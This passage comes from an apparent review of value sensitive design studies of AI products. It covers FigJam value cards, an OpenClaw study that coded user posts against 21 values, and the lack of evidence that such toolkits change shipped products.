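The two toolkits make the list longer but don't remove the problem. The FigJam cards reduce part of it, because designers have to decide what a value means when it conflicts with another. The designer who reconsidered automatic breaks had to ask who was making the decision, and a printed definition of autonomy would not have settled that. But the designer still answered on the students' behalf. For a product about student life, the next step would be to show both versions to students.

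The OpenClaw study is the best evidence that the critics have a point. The nine added values accounted for 60 per cent of the posts and included the second, third and fourth most common values. A team using only the original list would have had to ignore dependability and cost or force them into categories such as trust and human welfare. For someone who relies on an agent to send invoices, a silent failure can mean a missed rent payment. Dependability is therefore an ethical concern, even though a defender of the list could reply that an affordable, reliable product is an ordinary commercial aim that designers would think of without help from ethics.

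The longer list may have influenced the results as well. The language model could propose a value outside the 21, but it did so for only 704 posts, about 1 per cent. Either the list covered nearly everything people cared about, or the model tended to choose from the labels it was given.

### From concept to product

The toolkit and prayer studies produced sketches, ratings and discussions, and the researchers did not follow any concept through to release. The OpenClaw study concerns a product already in use, but it made its recommendations after people had installed the agent and did not test those recommendations. System prompts would be the quickest route to a released product, since a company could act on the survey by editing a few lines.

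None of these studies follows an AI company using VSD or the Envisioning Cards on one of its own products. Microsoft's Judgment Call comes closest, because it is a game based on VSD that a large AI developer made for product teams, but its existence does not show that it changed Microsoft's products. Nine of the 30 designers who rated the FigJam toolkit worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, but their answers about adopting it described only what they intended to do.

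Researchers could check what happens next fairly easily. A FigJam board records the cards a team chose, the concepts it placed on the map and any notes it made. If a company allowed it, researchers could save the board on the day of the session, compare it with the product a year later and ask the engineers why any safeguards were missing.
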